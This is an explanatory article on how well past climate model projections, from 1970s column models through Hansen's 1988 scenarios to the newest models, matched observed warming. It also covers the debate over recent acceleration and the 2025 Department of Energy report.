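From the 1970s until recently, the planet warmed at a fairly steady rate of about 0.2°C per decade. If the rate has risen, a projection that matched the earlier rate may not match the later one. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, tested for a change in the rate using five temperature records. They first estimated and subtracted the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the sun's cycle. Then they tested whether one straight line could still describe the warming since 1970, comparing it with a smooth curve and a line with a single bend.

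With the raw temperatures, neither a bent line nor a smooth curve fit better than a straight line at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With the adjusted temperatures, both fit better at more than 98 percent confidence in all five records. The bent line changes slope in 2013 or 2014 and has since risen by 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade, depending on the record, while the smooth curve gives a current rate of 0.25 to 0.29°C per decade. Foster and Rahmstorf accept that both cannot be right, and they favour the bent line because it agrees better with straight lines fitted to ten years at a time. Their evidence that warming has sped up is therefore stronger than their evidence about how much it has sped up.

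The climate scientist Nathan Lenssen thought the methods were generally sound but had two reservations. In *How robust is our accelerometer?* (2026), he pointed out that nobody can remove natural variation perfectly and that the statistical tests did not allow for errors in removing it. His second reservation was that the researchers had not investigated the cause of the faster warming, which is needed to forecast the future rate. Hausfather and the researcher Lund were also cautious, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*. Foster replied under Lenssen's post that estimates of the current rate ranged from 0.24 to 0.30°C per decade, and that nobody he knew still believed in the old rate of slightly below 0.2.

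Other evidence also suggests that warming has sped up. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and rose by 0.27°C per decade over 2016–2025 (range 0.2 to 0.4). It attributes the high rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker cooling from aerosols. Lenssen averaged runs of the newest climate models, leaving out models with an unlikely transient response, and found that the warming rate rose from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 in 2013–2025. Individual runs varied so much that the rates for the two periods overlapped, which helps explain why the change is hard to detect in a single real-world record.

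Warming can speed up without the climate being more sensitive. Foster and Rahmstorf cite an estimate that human-caused forcing rose by 0.4 watts per square metre per decade in 2000–2009 and by 0.6 in 2010–2019, mainly because aerosol cooling weakened. At an implied TCR of 1.85°C, those increases give warming of 0.20°C and 0.30°C per decade, a speed-up of about the size that most researchers estimate. Estimates of aerosol forcing are uncertain, so this explanation is plausible but not settled. If it is right, the older projections had an error in their inputs. Manabe, Mitchell, Benton and Broecker did not include aerosols in their forecasts, so they could not have anticipated the effect of countries cleaning up their sulphur pollution.

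### Why the newest models run hot

More elaborate models have not matched the measured global average temperature more closely. Modelling centres run their models through a shared set of experiments, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, so that researchers can compare them. According to RealClimate, the long-term trend in the generation of about 2011 fits the measured temperatures well. The full set of 37 models from the newest generation, which the IPCC used in its 2021 report, simulates warming about 25 percent faster than measured since 1970.

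A few models with very high climate sensitivity raise the average warming rate of the newest generation, because a plain average weights every model equally. These models are more sensitive than any in the previous generation, and their sensitivity is above the range consistent with measurements. Modellers trace most of the excess to clouds, the feedback that Charney's group found hardest to estimate in 1979.

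RealClimate's comparison also shows a subset of models whose transient climate response falls within the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C. These models come much closer to the measurements. This is weaker evidence for them than it seems, because researchers derived the range partly from past warming, so models chosen to fit it will tend to match the past. The years after 2014 are a fairer test, since the newest models used estimated rather than measured causes of climate change from 2015 onwards.

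For its 2021 report, the IPCC weighted models by how well they performed, instead of averaging them all equally as it had before. Hausfather compared measured temperatures with both versions. Over the past two decades, the measurements were generally slightly below the plain average of all 37 models, and in 2025 they matched it almost exactly. Temperatures from 2023 to 2025 were above the central estimate of the IPCC's weighted projection but generally within its range. Agreement in one year is weak evidence that a model has the right rate of warming, because a model that was too cool in 1970 can warm too fast and still reach the right temperature.

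### The 2025 Department of Energy report

Models that run hot became a political issue in July 2025, when the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose its five authors, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Roy Spencer and McKitrick. They argued that climate models overestimate warming at the surface and higher in the atmosphere, and that combining overly sensitive models with implausibly high emissions scenarios exaggerates future warming.

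In September, more than 85 climate scientists organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp published a reply of over 400 pages, in which they accused the panel of citing research selectively and misrepresenting it. Hausfather objected to how the panel had used his work. It had reproduced a chart from the supplement to the 2020 study, which showed that old projections overestimated future CO2, but left out the study's main finding that the projections were skillful.

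Most of the old projections overestimated CO2, some by as much as 40 ppm. Among those from the 1970s, only Mitchell's had it rising at about the right rate. But this is an error in the models' inputs and doesn't show that the models respond too strongly. Total forcing, which also includes other gases and aerosols, fell within the range of estimates for nine of the 17 projections.

The panel's criticism was stronger for the newest models, whose simple average warms too fast at the surface. But the IPCC had recognised this four years earlier and corrected for it in its main projection. The criticism also doesn't fit the early projections well. Apart from Hansen's scenarios A and B, none from 1970 to 1988 warmed more than about a third too fast, and the least accurate of all, Rasool and Schneider's, showed far too little warming.

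## What went wrong, and what went right, in James Hansen's 1988 forecast?

James Hansen presented his group's projections to a US Senate committee on 23 June 1988. Scenario B, the middle of the three, projected about 54 percent more warming per decade than occurred between 1988 and 2017. Slightly more than half of that excess came from assuming too much greenhouse gas, and the rest came from a model that was too sensitive to it. Much of the error in the gases arose because the team designed its scenarios before governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs.

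### The model and the three scenarios

In *Global Climate Changes as Forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies Three-Dimensional Model* (1988), Hansen, Fung and colleagues ran NASA's general circulation model from 1958 onwards under three scenarios. They fixed the heat carried by ocean currents at present-day values, so the ocean could absorb heat but its currents could not change as the planet warmed. The model's equilibrium climate sensitivity was 4.2°C, above the range that Sherwood and colleagues gave in 2020, so it was likely to overestimate warming even with the correct greenhouse gas concentrations.

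The main assumptions are below. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later* (2018), McKitrick and Christy calculated the 2017 CO2 levels from the 1988 paper's formulas. The measured level that year was 407 ppm.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 | Yearly rise grows by 1.5% a year | Growth of the yearly rise slows to zero by 2010, then CO2 rises 1.9 ppm a year | Rises 1.5 ppm a year until 2000, then stays level |
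| CO2 in 2017 | 410 ppm | 403 ppm | 368 ppm |
| Methane | Keeps rising | Rises slightly more slowly | Stops rising by 2000 |
| CFCs | Emissions grow 3% a year | Growth slows from 3% a year to zero by 2010 | Emissions fall to zero between 1990 and 2000 |
| Large volcanic eruptions | None | 1995 and 2015 | 1995 and 2015 |

The 1.5 percent in scenario A has confused many people. Hansen wrote of growing emissions, but the numbers in the model are yearly rises in concentration, as the blogger Nick Stokes explains in Moyhu's *Hansen's 1988 prediction scenarios* (2018). In scenario A, CO2 rises by about 1.60 ppm in the first year after 1988 and by 1.63 ppm in the next. The model never used tonnes of CO2, and the measured concentration stayed close to both A and B. Some critics nevertheless conclude that scenario A came true because the world's emissions in tonnes have grown by more than 1.5 percent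 a year.

Those two scenarios have nearly the same CO2, differing by only 0.44 ppm in 2000, but they differ more in their CFCs. In scenario A, the team doubled the amounts of the two main CFCs to stand in for other gases whose growth nobody could estimate well. Forcing from CFCs rises in proportion to their concentration, while forcing from CO2 rises only with the logarithm of its concentration, so under steady percentage growth CFC forcing increases much faster. Climate Audit's *Hansen 1988* (2008), a post on a blog often critical of climate scientists, calculated that CFCs eventually contribute nearly twice as much forcing as CO2 in scenario A, which Hansen's paper did not make clear.

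Hansen described the scenarios inconsistently. In the paper, his team called B "perhaps the most plausible of the three" and wrote that A must eventually be "on the high side of reality". In testimony the year before, he had also picked B, while guessing that the world was heading somewhere between A and B. But in his Senate testimony, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen 1988), he called A "business as usual" and C "draconian emission cuts", though he used B for his maps of future warming. Anyone who heard only "business as usual" could reasonably have taken A as the forecast.

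### How much of the error came from the gases?

Hansen's team did well on CO2. Its figures for methane, nitrous oxide and CFCs were too high, according to RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018). Hausfather and colleagues found that total human-caused forcing in scenario B grew 27 percent faster than their best estimate of what happened. In a comment under McKitrick and Christy's post, Stokes put the scenario's warming from 1988 to 2017 at 0.28°C per decade, against a measured rate of about 0.18. These figures are enough to separate the error in the forcing from the error in the model's response to it.

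1. Scenario B warmed 1.54 times as fast as the planet.
2. Its forcing grew 1.27 times as fast as the real forcing.
3. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21 percent more than the planet did for each unit of forcing.

With the right forcing, scenario B would have warmed by about 0.22°C per decade. So of its excess warming of 0.10°C per decade, about 0.06°C came from forcing that was too high and 0.04°C from a model that warmed too much for a given forcing. This is why scenario B scored much better on implied TCR than on warming over time.

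RealClimate made a similar correction for 1984 to 2017, with a result more favorable to the model. Because the forcing in scenario B was 20 to 30 percent too high, it took 20 to 30 percent off the scenario's trend and got 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade, close to the measured 0.19 to 0.21. But removing an excess of 20 to 30 percent takes a cut of only 17 to 23 percent, which gives 0.22 to 0.23°C per decade, still slightly too warm. RealClimate also estimated that a sensitivity of about 3.6°C, instead of 4.2°C, would have matched the measurements better, but cautioned that this assumes warming over a few decades scales with equilibrium warming, which is only roughly true.

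The response error could be anywhere from 2 to 59 percent, because Hausfather and colleagues' range for scenario B's implied TCR score is 0.41 to 0.98.

Implied TCR is unreliable when forcing rises very fast, as in scenario A, or levels off, as in scenario C, so these two scenarios are poorer tests of the model. Scenario A's forcing grew 97 percent too fast and its warming about 62 percent too fast, so dividing warming by forcing makes the model's response look about 18 percent too weak. The same calculation for scenario C makes the response look about 72 percent too strong. Scenario B's forcing was closest to reality, so its 21 percent is the best of the three estimates.

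### How the Montreal Protocol changed the inputs

Hansen's team designed its scenarios in 1983. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs because they damage the ozone layer. When Hansen testified nine months later, the CFC assumptions in scenarios A and B were already out of date.

Those assumptions were not unreasonable. Hansen, Lacis and Prather (1989), in *Greenhouse Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons and Other Trace Gases*, estimated that CFCs and related gases were providing about a quarter of each year's growth in greenhouse forcing. They calculated that the contribution from CFCs would have overtaken that of CO2 if production had kept growing as it did in the early 1970s. Production growth had therefore slowed before the treaty, so the protocol cannot account for the whole difference. But Hansen and Sato (2001) found that the growth of forcing from greenhouse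 gases peaked near 1980 at almost 5 watts per square metre per century and then fell to about 3, and they gave international action most of the credit for the decline.

Greenhouse gases followed a path that none of the three scenarios contained. Climate Audit's *Hansen Scenarios A and B* (2008) compared the scenarios with measurements and found that CFC levels were even lower than in scenario C, the one with "draconian" cuts, while CO2 rose about as fast as in scenario B. Hansen's team had tightened or loosened the limits on every gas together, but governments restricted one group of gases and left CO2 alone. Hansen's team doubted scenario A because limited resources would eventually slow its growth. Climate Audit doubted that resource limits would ever have restrained CFCs.

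RealClimate calculated that scenario B's overestimate of CFCs was almost as large as its total excess forcing. Its overestimates of methane and nitrous oxide roughly cancelled out the human causes of warming that Hansen's team had left out. If CFCs had followed scenario B, actual forcing would have grown perhaps 20 to 30 percent faster, adding about 0.04 to 0.05°C of warming per decade at the planet's measured response. The limits on CFCs therefore made the forecast less accurate by reducing actual warming.

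Hansen also overestimated methane. Its growth slowed without a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, and scientists later lowered their estimates of how much methane had been in the air in the 1980s, so part of the error was in his starting figures.

### Did scenario C fit best?

The dispute over these scenarios dates from 1998, when the climatologist Pat Michaels told Congress that Hansen's forecast had been wrong by 300 percent. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, reports that Michaels had deleted scenarios B and C from the chart, leaving only A. Climate Audit criticized Michaels for not showing all three scenarios and Hansen for calling A business as usual.

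On the thirtieth anniversary of the testimony, Michaels returned to the subject with the meteorologist Ryan Maue in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, *Thirty Years On, How Well Do Global Warming Predictions Stand Up?* (Michaels and Maue, 2018). They considered all three scenarios and judged C the most accurate, arguing that surface temperature had not risen significantly since 2000 if one discounted the strong El Niño of 2015–16. Scenario C also levelled off after 2000. They wrote that the planet was behaving as if the world had capped its emissions 18 years earlier, and that governments should therefore plan for milder warming.

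Michaels and Maue were right that scenario C's temperatures were closest to the record up to 2017, as Hausfather and colleagues' scores confirm. But they described the scenarios only as CO2 emissions paths, without mentioning methane or CFCs. They also said C held emissions constant, when Hansen's team had held the concentration constant, which would have required deep emissions cuts. Moyhu and Climate Audit concluded that the real forcing fell between B and C, and RealClimate put C's forcing about 40 percent too low. A sound model should then have produced temperatures between those of B and C, where the measurements fell. Scenario C came close because its forcing was too low and the model's response was too strong, and the two errors partly offset each other.

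McKitrick and Christy made the criticism more carefully. They pointed out that 2017, which supporters had used to show that the forecast had come true, was a bad year for checking it. El Niño had just warmed the real planet, while scenarios B and C were still cooling from an imaginary 2015 eruption as strong as Mount Agung's in 1963. Both effects made the forecast and the observed temperatures look closer than they should have. This is a good objection to comparing single years. The imaginary eruption also makes scenario B's 30-year trend slightly lower than its gases alone would have produced.

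They therefore compared trends from 1982 to 2017 and found that scenarios A and B warmed significantly faster than the planet, while C matched it. They saw no reason to correct the forcing, because the CO2 forecast had been nearly right and, in their view, the conversion of gases into forcing is part of the test. They added that if the overestimates of CFCs and methane explained the whole mismatch, those gases must have a very strong influence in the model. They suggested another explanation, a "Scenario D" in which greenhouse gases keep rising but have very little effect after the 1990s.

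The objection to correcting the forcing is weak because McKitrick and Christy agreed that scenario B's concentrations of CFCs and methane were too high, which is an error in the model's inputs rather than in how it calculated their effect. CFCs also mattered in the real atmosphere, where they supplied about a quarter of the yearly growth in forcing in the late 1980s. The critics had a stronger case that the model ran warm. Correcting the forcing removes about 0.06 of the 0.10°C excess, so supporters who blame the whole miss on emissions overstate their case. Scenario D could be checked against later years, because it implies that temperatures should have levelled off as they did in scenario C.

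### How the verdict changed after 2017

Temperatures did not level off. The January 2026 update of RealClimate's comparison gives a measured trend of 0.23°C per decade from 1984 to 2025, against 0.35 for scenario A, 0.29 for B and 0.15 for C. For scenario B the skill score is

1 − (0.29 − 0.23) / 0.23 = 0.74

The table compares the scores over four periods. The third row gives Hausfather and colleagues' medians, and the others are calculated from the published trends and NASA's temperature record. Because the trends are rounded, small differences between scores mean little.

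| Years | Measured warming per decade | Skill, A | Skill, B | Skill, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–2017 | 0.19°C | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 1984–2017 | 0.19°C | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 1988–2017 | about 0.18°C | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 1984–2025 | 0.23°C | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Scenario C scores best in every period ending in 2017, but scenario B scores best in the period ending in 2025. The scores also depend on the starting year. Scenario C scores 0.84 from 1984, about when the team ran the model, but only 0.66 from 1988, when the paper came out.

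Between the two periods that start in 1984, the measured trend rose by 0.04°C per decade, while scenario B's rose by 0.01 and scenario C's fell by 0.01. Scenario C's warming slows because its forcing stops growing, so it is likely to fall further behind measured warming. Scenario B is still about a quarter too warm. Its match with measurements has improved partly because of the record heat since 2023 and perhaps partly because of weaker aerosol cooling, a change Hansen's team did not include.

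RealClimate also tested the scenarios against a forecast that temperature would stay at its 1964–1983 average, and all three beat it.

### The claim that warming had already begun

In 1988, Hansen's statement that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate troubled other scientists more than his scenarios did. He told senators that the planet was about 0.4°C warmer than its 1950–1980 average, and that natural variation had only about a 1 percent chance of producing that much warming. He was therefore 99 percent confident that the warming was real, but he claimed only "a high degree of confidence" that greenhouse gases were the cause, since showing that chance was an unlikely explanation did not by itself identify the right one.

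Many colleagues thought it was premature for Hansen to claim that he had detected the greenhouse signal. In *1988*, a draft book chapter, Hansen (2021) recalls a NASA meeting on the morning of the hearing. Ichtiaque Rasool, whose 1971 projection had shown far too little warming, said at the meeting that no respectable scientist would make that claim. Hansen replied that he knew one who was about to make it.

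Later evidence supports Hansen. RealClimate used a newer NASA model to estimate the temperatures that natural causes alone would have produced, and found that measured temperatures had been outside that range since about 1978. Even after doubling the estimate of natural variability, every year after 1985 was more than three standard deviations warmer than expected from natural causes alone. That test relies on a climate model's estimate of natural variability, but the measured warming since 1988 does not, and it has continued for almost four decades.

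## Were the accurate projections right for the right reasons?

Hansen's scenario B assumed too much forcing and used a model that responded to it too strongly, and both errors raised its projected warming. Several models from the 1970s also responded too strongly, but their projections assumed too little forcing. These errors offset each other, so the projected warming was about right partly by luck.

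### How two errors cancelled

Hausfather and colleagues think that ignoring the ocean's delay explains the high implied TCR of five projections from the 1970s (Manabe, Mitchell, Benton, Broecker and Nordhaus). Leaving out every gas except CO2 lowered the projected warming, because it made the forcing too small. Nic Lewis, a researcher whose own estimates of climate sensitivity are low, wrote in a comment published with McKitrick's review that total forcing has grown more than 50 percent faster than forcing from CO2 alone since 1970. A projection that included only CO2, and got it exactly right, would therefore have had less than two-thirds of the real increase in forcing.

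Mitchell is the clearest case because he was the only one in the 1970s to project CO2 rising at about the right rate. His scores are enough for a rough reconstruction.

1. He scored 0.41 on implied TCR and erred on the high side, so his model warmed about 59 percent too much for each unit of forcing.
2. He scored 0.91 on warming over time, so his warming rate was within about 9 percent of the measured one.
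3. Dividing 0.91 and 1.09 by 1.59 gives 0.57 and 0.69. His forcing therefore grew at 57 to 69 percent of the real rate, which fits Lewis's estimate.

Manabe's 1970 projection had the same pattern in a milder form. It scored 0.84 on warming over time and 0.51 on implied TCR, so its response was about 49 percent too strong.

Nordhaus's model responded about 21 percent too strongly to forcing, and his forcing was not low enough to offset the error. He left out the other gases, but he had CO2 rising so fast that his forcing was still at the high end of the estimates. As a result, his projected warming was a third too fast.

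A third error, low climate sensitivity, helped offset the models' omission of ocean delay. McKitrick lists sensitivities of 2.3°C for Manabe and Mitchell, 2.4°C for Benton, Sawyer and Broecker, and 2.0°C for Nordhaus, but he could not tell whether these were equilibrium or transient figures. The two are the same in a model with no ocean delay. By later estimates, the values are low for equilibrium sensitivity and mostly high for transient sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 3°C and still no ocean delay, the projections would have been noticeably too warm.

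How much the errors cancelled depends on aerosols. In his 2017 comparison, Hausfather wrote that aerosol cooling had largely offset the warming from the other gases since 1970, so leaving both out made little difference. If the offset had been complete, the real forcing would have been about a third lower than Lewis's figure, and the climate's response per unit of forcing about 50 percent stronger. The excess response in Manabe's and Mitchell's models would then almost disappear, and they would have been right for the right reasons. Estimates of aerosol forcing are too uncertain to settle this, and the range for Mitchell's score on implied TCR runs from −0.26 to 0.90.

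### Why Sawyer scored well on both measures

John Sawyer's 1972 projection scored 0.83 on both warming over time and implied TCR. He expected CO2 to rise by 25 percent by 2000 and the planet to warm by 0.6°C. The measured warming from 1969 to 2000 was 0.51 to 0.56°C. Gavin Schmidt identified Sawyer's projection as the most accurate early one on both temperature and forcing, but called its accuracy "somewhat fortuitous".

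CO2 rose by about 15 percent, from roughly 322 ppm in 1970 to 370 ppm in 2000, which gives a forcing of 0.74 watts per square metre. Sawyer's 25 percent rise would have given 1.19. Like the others, he left out the remaining greenhouse gases. If total forcing grew 50 percent faster than CO2 forcing, the real total was about 1.1 watts, so his overestimate of CO2 roughly made up for the gases he omitted.

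His response also benefited from a shortcut. His 0.6°C is exactly a quarter of his 2.4°C sensitivity, as if warming rose in proportion to CO2. The logarithmic formula gives 0.77°C for a 25 percent rise, so the shortcut cut his warming by about a fifth. Including an ocean delay would also have reduced it. The 1970s projection with the best pair of scores therefore also relied on errors that cancelled. Because they cancelled within the forcing and within the response, rather than between the two, the implied TCR cannot detect them.

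### Broecker's natural cycle

The natural cycle that Broecker added to his CO2 warming in 1975 came from an ice core drilled at Camp Century in northwestern Greenland. Snow that forms in colder air contains less oxygen-18, a heavy form of oxygen, so the ice layers preserve a rough record of temperature. Willi Dansgaard and his colleagues had found that cycles of 80 and 180 years explained much of the core's variation over 800 years.

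Broecker extended these cycles into the future. He expected the cooling since 1940 to end within about a decade, after which natural warming would add to the warming from CO2 for some 40 years. As a check, he measured the time from each of nine earlier warm peaks in the core to the next cold point. The intervals ranged from 25 to 55 years, which put the next cold point between 1965 and 1995.

Global temperature began to climb in 1976 and 1977, soon after Broecker published his projection. But in *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*, Broecker (2017) called his success "dumb luck". Ice cores from southern and central Greenland did not contain the cycles Dansgaard had found in the Camp Century core. The Camp Century record turned out to resemble the history of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a regional pattern of pressure and winds whose ups and downs do not appear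 in the global temperature record.

The mid-century cooling had another cause. According to *Aerosols* (2026), part of the American Institute of Physics (AIP) history of climate science, researchers in the 1990s found that industrial haze, and to a lesser extent volcanoes, had held down temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere for several decades. The opening condition of *Climatic change*, that man-made dust was unimportant, was therefore false.

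"Dumb luck" is a fair description of Broecker's timing, which he took from the natural cycle, but it is too harsh on the rest of his projection. In his table, the CO2 effect alone grows from 0.29°C in 1970 to 1.10°C in 2010, or 0.20°C per decade, which is about the rate at which the planet has warmed since the 1970s. If the natural warming he expected had also occurred, the planet would have warmed faster than it did.

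Broecker's CO2 calculation also contained errors that cancelled only for a time. His projected CO2 level was close to the measured one until 2000 (373 ppm against 370), but by 2016 it was too high (424 ppm against 404). Over the same years, his temperature projection went from reasonably close to considerably too warm.

### Rasool and Schneider's cooling

Rasool and Schneider, in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Aerosols* (1971), asked whether CO2 or dust could set off a runaway change in climate. They modelled a single column of air in 60 layers, each half a kilometre thick. For each increase in CO2, they calculated how much less infrared radiation would escape to space and how much the air had to warm to restore the balance. Doubling CO2 warmed the air by only 0.8°C, about a third of Manabe and Wetherald's figure. They estimated that a 10 percent rise in CO2 over the next 30 years would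 add as little as 0.1°C.

Dust had a much larger effect. In their model the particles lay within a kilometre of the ground, where they scattered sunlight back to space but trapped little heat because they were almost as warm as the surface. The cooling also grew faster as dust built up, while each addition of CO2 caused less warming than the last. Four times as much dust would cool the planet by up to 3.5°C, which they thought could trigger an ice age. They based the fourfold rise on estimates that dust had perhaps doubled in 60 years and that humanity's potential to pollute would grow six- to eightfold in the next 50 years.

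The skill score of 0.19 seems to measure only the CO2 half of the paper, because the 0.1°C of warming they expected over 30 years is about 19 percent of the warming that occurred. Their cooling projection was conditional, and they added that nuclear power might have largely replaced fossil fuels by then. If they had presented 3.5°C of cooling over 50 years as their forecast, it would have scored about −4.

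Rasool and Schneider's estimate of climate sensitivity was low mainly for two reasons, according to Schmidt. They left out the absorption of sunlight by water vapour, and they did not let the stratosphere (the layer of air above the weather) cool as CO2 rises. A cooler stratosphere sends less heat to space, so the surface has to warm more. In a note, Rasool and Schneider attributed their disagreement with Manabe and Wetherald's result to different absorption data, a different treatment of the upper air and a different way of handling the overlap between CO2 and water vapour. They argued that the exact warming from a doubling of CO2 mattered less than the levelling off of warming as CO2 increases.

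Schneider identified the problems with the CO2 calculation in a 1975 paper, and when he redid it with Thompson in 1981, the new projection scored 0.76. He also corrected the dust calculation. Critics had quickly found flaws in it, some of which he and Rasool acknowledged, according to Peterson and colleagues. By 1975 Schneider and a collaborator had checked the cooling against the effects of volcanic eruptions and found that the first paper had overestimated it. They now concluded that CO2 warming "dominates the surface temperature patterns soon after 1980", as quoted by AIP.

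The assumption about dust also failed. Rain washes particles out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, so haze stops building up when emissions stop growing, whereas CO2 stays in the air far longer and accumulates. The big industrial countries were also passing clean-air laws. But Rasool and Schneider were right that aerosols cool the planet on balance. This was still disputed in the 1970s, and most of the more accurate forecasters had left aerosol cooling out of their projections.

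### Could the forecasters have tuned their models?

Modellers tune a model by adjusting its uncertain settings until the output matches measurements. If the recent trend then continues, the model's forecasts will look good whether or not it represents the climate correctly. Hausfather notes that even when modellers do not fit a model directly to past temperatures, they know the record, and it can influence the settings they choose for clouds and aerosols.

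In 1970 the temperature record contained almost nothing that modellers could have tuned their models to. The planet seemed to be cooling, and in 1981 Hansen and his colleagues still called the absence of warming "the major difficulty" in accepting the greenhouse theory. Broecker later calculated that the CO2 added between 1959 and 1975 should have warmed the planet by about 0.1°C, while temperatures could change by up to 0.3°C from one year to the next. A modeller who had tuned the climate sensitivity to those years would have got a figure near zero, or a negative one.

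The forecasters took their estimates of climate sensitivity from column models. These models depended on observations, such as the rate at which air cools with height, but those observations describe the present atmosphere and contain no information about how fast the planet will warm.

Hansen's 1981 team and Broecker were partial exceptions. Hansen's team fitted its ocean mixing rates, and Broecker shrank his Greenland cycle to about a quarter of its size so that the cycle and the CO2 effect together matched the previous century's temperatures. The fitted cycle was the part of Broecker's forecast that turned out to be wrong.

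By the 1990s the warming was plain, and modelers knew roughly how much to expect. The first three IPCC reports used simple models tuned to the results of general circulation models, so the simple models were not an independent check on the complex ones. Even the newest models cannot have been tuned very tightly to observed warming, since on average they run too warm. Still, a projection made in 2001, unlike one made in 1970, could have matched the next 15 years because its model reproduced a trend that was already visible.

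### How much of the accuracy was luck?

The scores for implied TCR are a rough guide, but they suggest that Mitchell's and Manabe's projections would have been useful without luck, though not excellent. With the right forcing, Mitchell's projected warming would have been about 59 percent too fast, and its score would have been about 0.41 instead of 0.91. Manabe's score would have fallen from 0.84 to about 0.51. Both would still have scored well above a forecast of no change, and far above one that extended the recent cooling.

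McKitrick suspects that luck played a larger part. He points out that the 1970s were unusually cold and cites evidence that a natural swing lasting decades sped up the warming from the late 1970s to 2008. Models in which CO2 caused all of this warming, he argues, would have needed too high a sensitivity to match it. Manabe and Sawyer can't have arrived at their sensitivities this way, because the warming had not happened yet. But a natural boost could have lifted real temperatures towards projections that were too warm. Broecker describes a change in the Pacific in 1976 and 1977, when less cold water began rising near the equator, and suggests that the ocean may have absorbed less heat afterwards. He also thought that the slow warming of the early 2000s might be this change reversing. If so, the boost should have faded, yet the planet has since warmed faster. Natural variation may have improved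 the early scores, but it can't explain five decades of warming.

Later work is also evidence against pure luck. If the early models had matched only because their errors cancelled, correcting the errors one at a time should have ruined the match. Manabe's laboratory had a realistic ocean in its model by 1993, and his projection with Stouffer that year scored 0.71 on warming over time and 0.87 on implied TCR, the joint highest of all. Similarly, Schneider found the mistake in his paper with Rasool by checking the physics and the effects of volcanoes, and he published his corrections in 1975, before the warming had started.

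Projecting the global average temperature was also easier than it looked. George Tselioudis, commenting under Schmidt's post, observed that greenhouse gases had dominated natural variability so thoroughly for 50 years that even models with no real ocean circulation and crude representations of clouds captured the trend. The early forecasters had identified the dominant cause and its approximate strength, so their projections could be accurate despite sizeable errors in nearly everything else. A good match to the global average is therefore weak evidence that a model handles clouds or ocean currents correctly. Checking that requires tests on other quantities.

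## Did the models get anything right besides average temperature?

A projection of global average temperature can come close to the measurements because its errors cancel, so early modellers' other predictions are a useful check. Between 1967 and about 1990, Manabe and his colleagues found that in their models rising CO2 cooled the stratosphere, warmed the Arctic faster than the rest of the planet, warmed land faster than sea, and warmed the ocean around Antarctica only slowly. Measurements have since broadly agreed with all four. Modellers have done much worse on trends in particular regions, and sea level projections from the 1980s ranged from a one-metre fall by 2100 to a three-metre rise.

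### A cooler stratosphere above a warmer surface

*Perspectives on the importance of complex systems in understanding our climate* (2022) explains that the temperature of the stratosphere, roughly 12 to 50 kilometres up, depends mainly on ozone, which warms it by absorbing sunlight, and CO2, which cools it by emitting infrared. Near the ground, extra CO2 traps more of the heat rising from the surface. The air below the stratosphere already absorbs most of the infrared that CO2 can absorb, so extra CO2 in the stratosphere mainly radiates more heat to space, and the layer cools.

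Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 column model was the first to calculate that CO2 would both warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere. The cooling was a surprise at the time, according to Down To Earth's *5 forecasts early climate models got right*. It is a useful test because other causes of warming leave a different pattern. A brighter sun, for example, would warm both layers. However, some of the measured cooling comes from ozone loss, which the 1967 model did not include. Ozone heats the stratosphere, and CFCs were destroying ozone in the same decades.

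For years the measurements did not clearly fit the prediction. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, write that early satellite and weather-balloon records showed little warming in the lower atmosphere compared with the surface. As researchers improved the records, they found substantial warming in the lower atmosphere and cooling in the stratosphere.

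One mismatch remains in the tropics. In models, the air several kilometres up warms faster than the surface. The real air there has warmed too, but less than in most simulations. Simpson and colleagues suspect a combination of natural variability, errors in the measurements and in the forcing that modellers used, and some models that are too sensitive. Researchers are still revising the measurements. A recent revision greatly reduced the warming in the record that had shown the most, which widened the gap with the models.

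### Faster warming in the Arctic and over land

In the general circulation model that Manabe and Wetherald ran in 1975, the Arctic warmed much more than the rest of the globe, partly because of the feedback from melting snow and ice. (UGA Extension's *How did those early climate predictions turn out* credits this result to a 1980 paper by Manabe and Stouffer.)

By 1983 most researchers expected polar temperatures to rise two to three times as much as the global average, according to Titus and Barth in *An Overview of the Causes and Effects of Sea Level Rise*. That was right for the Arctic, where the measured warming falls within the range of modern simulations. Modern models may understate how much faster the Arctic warms than the rest of the planet, although Simpson and colleagues note that natural variability has probably widened the gap in recent decades. But the 1983 expectation did not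 distinguish between the poles, and the ocean around Antarctica has barely warmed. The 1975 model could not have shown a difference between the poles because it covered only part of one hemisphere.

Simpson and colleagues say that the coarse models of the 1970s and 1980s already showed more warming over land than over sea, and measurements show the same pattern. Down To Earth dates the prediction later, to about 1990. Land warms more partly because it is drier. When sunlight or infrared heats a wet surface, much of the energy goes into evaporating water, so a dry surface warms more.

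### The slow warming of the Southern Ocean

Manabe needed a model with ocean currents to learn how warming would differ between the two hemispheres. In the early 1970s he was working to join his atmosphere model to the oceanographer Kirk Bryan's model of the world ocean, and in 1989 Stouffer, Manabe and Bryan published a warming experiment with a combined model of this kind. In that experiment, the Southern Ocean, which surrounds Antarctica, warmed far more slowly than the rest of the planet. No land blocks the strong winds there, and they keep drawing up deep water that the extra CO2 has not yet warmed. This water replaces the surface water that the air has begun to warm.

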